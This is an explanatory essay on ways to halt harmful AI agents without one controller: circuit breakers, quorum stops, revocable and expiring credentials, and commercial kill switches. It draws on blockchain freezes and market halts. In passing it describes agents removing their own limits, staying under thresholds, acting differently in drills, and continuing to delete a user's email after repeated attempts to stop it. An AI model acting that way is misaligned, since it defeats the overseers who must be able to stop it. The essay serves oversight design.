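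Large operators can censor a network that has no owner. After the 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, many of the businesses that help assemble Ethereum's blocks (the batches in which it records transactions) began leaving out sanctioned transactions. That November, almost 80% of new blocks came through such businesses. But Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and any block can include a transaction that earlier ones left out. If a share *s* of blocks excludes it, the average wait is 12/(1 − *s*) seconds, which is about a minute when *s* is 80% and only 20 minutes even when *s* is 99%. To keep the transactions out completely, operators with a majority of the network's voting power would also have had to reject other people's blocks that contained them.

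That is much better protection than Khan's email account had. It also means that a government trying to freeze a criminal agent's payments would need nearly every operator to cooperate, or a majority willing to overrule the rest.

Voting by token holders is easier to capture, because anyone with enough money can buy or borrow votes. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds and used it to win a vote at Beanstalk, a financial project on Ethereum. The winning proposal sent the project's funds to the attacker, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker used an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority act after one day, before the normal vote ended. A network that let token holders vote to halt agents in an emergency would face the same danger.

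Users of a decentralized network have a defence that Microsoft's customers lack, because they can copy the network and carry on without whoever has taken control of it. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, along with its large holding of tokens. The operators of the network's main computers froze his tokens. Sun then had those operators voted out, with the help of cryptocurrency exchanges that voted with their customers' deposited tokens. Within three weeks, many users had copied the whole blockchain, left out Sun's tokens and carried on under the name Hive.

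This freedom to leave limits what someone who captures a network can gain, if enough people leave together. But it also protects people a network excludes for good reason. If the members of an agent network voted to bar fraudulent agents, the fraudsters could copy the software, remove the rule and start a new network with anyone willing to join.

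## Emergency stops that no single party controls

Officials have misused central halts, and attackers have bought or stolen control of networks that had no central owner. It may still be possible to keep a way of halting harmful agents without giving it to one holder. Four designs try to do this:

| Design | Who triggers it | What it halts | How it fails if people or agents ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
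| Circuit breaker | A program, when a measured quantity crosses a set limit | Activity on the service that runs the program | Agents move to a service without one |
| Quorum stop | A set number of keyholders, acting together | Machines whose operators have agreed to obey | Operators who disobey keep their agents running |
| Revocable credentials | The issuer, and then each recipient who checks | The agent's dealings with those recipients | The agent finds recipients who don't check |
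| Expiring permissions | Nobody, since access ends unless someone renews it | Access to whatever requires the permission | The agent uses a stolen permission, or services that require none |

None of these emergency stops can switch off an agent on a machine whose owner wants it to keep running. They can only make the agent less useful by cutting it off from everyone who takes part.

### Circuit breakers on the stock market

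US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, the year after a crash in which prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Since 2013 the rule has been based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, every US exchange stops trading shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% limits stop applying at 3:25 pm, 35 minutes before the market closes.

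The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | Time of halt | Change in the index by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than when trading stopped, so the pause did not end the fall. It may still have given investors time to think and find buyers, but no one can know how prices would have moved on those mornings without it.

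A circuit breaker can also do harm before it takes effect. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and their selling pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models this effect mathematically. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as a halt approaches, because they won't be able to sell during it. Prices then swing more, and the halt becomes more likely.

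The prospect of a trading halt may have sped up selling in China in January 2016. A new rule there paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, whereas the first two American limits are six apart. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms found little sign of this "magnet effect" in March 2020, although the exchanges were reviewing a rule they run themselves.

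A harmful agent that knows a limit is near could also rush to send its most damaging messages first. Or it could stay just below the limit indefinitely, which a crowd of frightened investors can't do. Keeping the limit secret would make both harder, but then lawful businesses wouldn't know how much work they could give their agents.

The stock market's rule works partly because it binds every US exchange at once, so a seller can't move to another. Reid and colleagues treat it as the model for halting agents, but point out that an agent version would have to work across many platforms with no single operator.

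### Circuit breakers for agents

For a marketplace shared by several companies' agents, Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the agents' actions move together, and slowing or pausing the agents when the pattern looks dangerous. They also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, so people have time to step in.

Di Maio (2026), in *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures*, proposes circuit breakers in gateways, the services through which agents reach the outside world. The paper is a discussion draft for community groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, and is not an official W3C position. Each gateway would count the outgoing actions of all the agents it serves and slow them down when the total got too high. If many actions were aimed at the same person, account or web address, the gateway would pause them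 while it alerted the agents' owners.

Looking for a common target would work against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents went after one company. It would miss the invoice fraud, because each invoice goes to a different business. The total count might catch the fraudster, but only if he used one gateway. If every gateway allowed 500 emails a day, he could send 5,000 through ten of them without exceeding any gateway's limit. Gateway operators could prevent this by sharing their counts, though competitors may not want to reveal how busy their customers are.

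Di Maio also describes limits inside the agent, such as a maximum number of messages per hour. An agent that can rewrite its own settings might remove these limits because it gets more done without them. The draft therefore recommends storing them somewhere the agent can't write to and requiring the owner to confirm any change through a channel the agent can't use.

Di Maio proposes an emergency signal to the whole network that would put participating agents into a "conservative mode", in which owners would have to confirm every outgoing action. A W3C community group would vote to authorise the signal for a limited time. Anyone can join such a group, so an attacker could try to fill it with supporters, and Di Maio leaves open how to prevent misuse. Participation would be voluntary. A public registry would mark agents that stayed out, but they would keep running as before.

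### How many keyholders should have to agree

Suppose five organizations each hold a key to an emergency stop. The machines that run the agents stop once enough keyholders have signed an order. When somebody requests an unjustified stop, each keyholder has a 5% chance of agreeing, perhaps because of a mistake or a bribe. When a stop is justified, each has a 10% chance of being unreachable and otherwise agrees. The keyholders act independently.

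With *n* keyholders, of whom *k* must agree, a probability *p* of wrongly agreeing and a probability *u* of being unreachable,

chance of a wrongful stop = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *n*

chance of failing to stop = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *u*ʲ(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* keyholders out of *n*. The second sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1 because once that many are unreachable, too few remain to give the order. For five keyholders, the results are:

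| Keys needed | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of failing to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | about 0.00003% | 41% |

If any one of five keys can trigger a stop, an attacker needs to fool or bribe only one keyholder. If all five are needed, one unreachable keyholder can block the stop. Requiring three keeps both risks below 1%. If somebody requested an unjustified stop every week, a one-key system would approve about 12 a year, and a three-key system about one every 17 years.

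In practice, the keyholders may not act independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one event, such as a convincing false report or government pressure, leads all five to wrongly approve a stop. The chance of a wrongful stop then rises from 0.12% to 2.1% if three keys are required, and it is still 2% if all five are required. Choosing keyholders in different countries, who rely on different sources of information, would reduce this risk more than requiring more keys.

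Requiring more signatures also takes more time. If five keyholders each take an hour on average to answer, with random (exponentially distributed) delays, the first answer arrives after 12 minutes on average, the third after 47 minutes, and the fifth after 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and at this pace a group that needs three signatures would usually take longer.

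### How two blockchains stopped thefts

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Sui blockchain. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, the attacker moved about $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions, blocked the attacker's addresses. The other $162 million stayed on Sui.

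The validators could do this because a Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the network's stake. A validator's stake is the tokens that it and its backers commit to the network, and it determines the validator's voting weight. Validators with a third of the stake can therefore block a transaction by refusing to approve it, without stopping other people's payments.

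Getting the money back took a change to the network's software, because normally only the attacker's keys could move it. The change let another address act for the attacker in two transactions specified in advance. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) explains how the validators voted on it:

- Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, but the foundation's own stake didn't count.
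- More than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes.
- Voting could last seven days, or end after two if the remaining votes couldn't overturn a yes.

Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that voting ran from 27 to 29 May. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. Under the plan, the money would go into a wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec would each hold two, so none of them could spend the money alone, but any two could spend it without the third.

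Justin Bons, who founded the investment firm Cyber Capital, argued that the freeze proved Sui was centralized. According to ForkLog, he claimed that the founders own most of the tokens and control all 114 validators. The vote left out the foundation's stake, but this answers only part of his objection, because founders may hold tokens of their own. The vote came five days after the freeze, so token holders had a say in returning the money but not in freezing it. Other users praised the quick response. Both reactions are reasonable, because the groups that can act fastest are often the easiest to pressure.

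Berachain's validators stopped their whole blockchain on 3 November 2025. An attack on Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading system, and on other exchanges built from its code had drained about $128 million, according to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). Berachain's own exchange was one of those attacked. The validators acted within hours, crypto.news reports, and the network recovered $12.8 million after negotiating with the operator who held it.

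The halt also cut off all of Berachain's honest users. Validators had the repaired software by the next day, but the network stayed down until the companies that connect apps to it had also upgraded, according to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025). TodayOnChain's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* calls the decision to halt contentious, though one of the project's leaders defended it as responsible.

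A quorum stop would be weaker on an agent network than on Sui. A Sui validator who ignored the freeze couldn't have confirmed the attacker's transactions alone, because a transaction needs approval from many validators. An agent needs no approval from its peers to keep running, so the quorum couldn't stop one whose operator had altered the software to ignore stop orders.

A quorum could still freeze an agent's money. But the attacker on Sui moved more than a quarter of the stolen funds before the freeze, and an agent that expected a freeze could move its money faster.

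### Revocable credentials

With revocable credentials, the people and services an agent deals with ultimately decide whether to grant its requests. An issuer gives the agent a signed credential. When the agent asks for a job, a payment or data, the recipient checks the signature, then checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential, and refuses the request if it has.

An agent that checks its permissions only at the start of a task can miss later changes to them. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start of several days of negotiation, so it agrees to pay more than the company now allows. A second check just before the sale would have prevented this.

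Recipients also need a rule for when the issuer doesn't answer. If they accept the agent anyway, anybody who can block the check can get a revoked agent through. If they refuse it, an outage at the issuer stops every honest agent with that issuer's credentials. Browser makers faced the same choice with the certificates that identify websites, and most chose to have the browser accept a certificate it couldn't check.

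If everyone relied on one credential issuer, that issuer alone would hold the power to halt agents. Having several issuers avoids this, but an agent that loses one credential can try to get another elsewhere. No issuer is widely trusted today. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, whose free, automatic certificates made encrypted websites almost universal, but say nobody has the authority or funding to do the same for agents.

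An agent can also keep asking until it finds a recipient who doesn't check credentials. It needs ten attempts on average if 90% of translators check, and 100 if 99% do, which might take a few minutes. Revocation would therefore do little to stop the invoice fraudster from finding a translator. It would protect a bank or a power grid much better, because an organization that checks every credential can turn away a revoked agent even if others don't check.

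Registries can withdraw tools in a similar way. Hidden instructions that an attacker adds to a popular tool can spread to agents at dozens of companies within hours. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign each release and that registries quickly tell users when a tool is no longer safe. But this helps only agents that check the registry again. Withdrawing a tool from several registries at once would also require their operators to cooperate, and they have no forum for arranging that.

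### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission stops an agent if people do nothing. The issuer grants access for a fixed time, and the agent has to ask for more before that time runs out. Recipients can check the expiry time without contacting the issuer.

Permissions that expire sooner allow faster stops. If a permission lasts an hour and its issuer decides at a random moment not to renew it, the agent keeps its access for half an hour on average and an hour at most. Five-minute permissions cut the average to two and a half minutes, but a million agents would send more than 3,000 renewal requests every second.

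Short permissions also make agents more dependent on the renewal service. If that service fails for three hours, every agent with a one-hour permission stops. If permissions last 24 hours and renewals are spread evenly through the day, about one in eight agents stop.

Several parties could share the power to renew agents' permissions, but if each renewal needed three of five signatures, honest agents would lose access whenever three keyholders couldn't be reached. In the earlier example, the same absence makes an emergency order fail and leaves harmful agents running. With a 0.86% chance of this absence at each renewal, agents that renew hourly would lose access about every five days, and agents that renew daily about three times a year.

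Individual companies already use expiring permissions. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends the time-limited credentials that cloud services offer, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". According to SiliconANGLE, one of CrowdStrike's products gives each agent its own identity and grants it access only for the length of a task.

An agent can get around an expiry time by finding someone else's credential. If the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in July had lasted only an hour, they might have expired by then. A fraudster can run an open-weight model at home without permission, so an expiry would affect him only when his agent used a service that checked for it.

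### What companies can already buy

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch in autumn 2026, after one of its executives told SiliconANGLE in September that the company didn't have a kill switch in the form customers might expect. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a customer's security staff can use the switch to end an agent's program, prevent it from restarting, and cut off its access to the company network. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring agents on customers' own devices that CrowdStrike (2026) introduced on 1 September.

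Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". OpenAI had the same difficulty before the July attack.

Nvidia's Sentry runs on a separate chip that the agent can't reach. According to NVIDIA (2026), everything the agent sends to its model passes through this chip, where Sentry decrypts each request and checks it against the owner's rules. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's software environment to look for tampering. Nvidia says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. An agent that loses its only connection to a model can't plan its next step, so cutting that connection could be a very effective local stop.

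Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Nvidia's Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch. Its companion software, OpenShell, is already available as open source. OpenShell isolates agents and blocks their access to files, tools and networks unless the owner's rules allow it.

These products help a business stop its own agents, but a fraudster has no reason to install them. They also leave the decision with one party, and it may be unclear who that is when an agent comes as part of other software. IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should stop the agent in that case. If many businesses buy the same kill switch, one faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024 could halt all their agents at once.

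### What exists only as a draft

There is no standard way for one organization to stop another's agent. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026) describes this gap for agents that manage communications networks. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The draft proposes no solution yet and expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

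In a draft, Wu finds that operators mostly stop agents by ending the program or revoking its keys. Both methods lose the agent's unfinished work, and ending the program also leaves no record of what the agent was doing. Some harnesses can pause an agent and resume it later, but outsiders can't use this feature. Wu calls for a standard connection through which an authorised outsider could order a stop and get a guaranteed response, and for intermediate measures such as narrowing an agent's task, suspending it, or undoing its recent actions.

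A standard stop message would make quorum stops easier to build, because keyholders could send the same order to agents from different makers. But Wu mainly has in mind a network operator with a central control system, and the draft leaves open who else could give orders.

| Mechanism for agents | Status in late 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | On sale | The customer's security staff |
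| Nvidia's OpenShell | Available as open-source software | Whoever runs it |
| Nvidia's Sentry | Announced as part of a reference design | The owner of the hardware |
| Time-limited credentials | In use at cloud services | The issuer |
| Removal from the MCP registry | In use | The registry's maintainers |
| IETF standard for stopping agents | Problem statement only | Not settled |
| W3C network-wide "conservative mode" | Discussion draft | A group vote |
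| Halt across several platforms | No agreed procedure | Nobody yet |

With the emergency stops already in use, one party controls the stop in each place, and the only proposal to share the decision is a discussion draft. A business will pay for a way to stop its own agents, but it has less reason to pay for one that protects strangers. Operators who act together also take a legal risk. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what would protect an operator whose halt interrupted other people's business. A law could protect operators who halt agents in good faith, but it would need to let people harmed by a careless halt claim compensation.

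### Testing whether agents stop

An agent might disobey even its own user. The America First Policy Institute reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, said her agent kept deleting her email after she had repeatedly tried to stop it. She had to run to her computer to shut it down.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, in which an organization orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. It also recommends testing the agents as a team, since the July attack showed that agents can do things together that separate tests would miss, and giving them no access to real systems until they pass. It's unclear how many organizations run such drills.

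A drill for a shared stop would also need to test people. Organisers could send keyholders an unannounced order and count how many answered in time, which would replace the example's assumed 10% with a measured figure. They could also send an unjustified request to see who wrongly agreed. Finally, they could withdraw a test agent's credential to see which recipients still accepted it.

Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may act differently in a test than in ordinary use, where its incentives can change. An agent that behaves well in a drill could therefore still resist a real order. A drill is more informative if someone cuts off the agent's access and then tries to use its old credentials, because the result doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.
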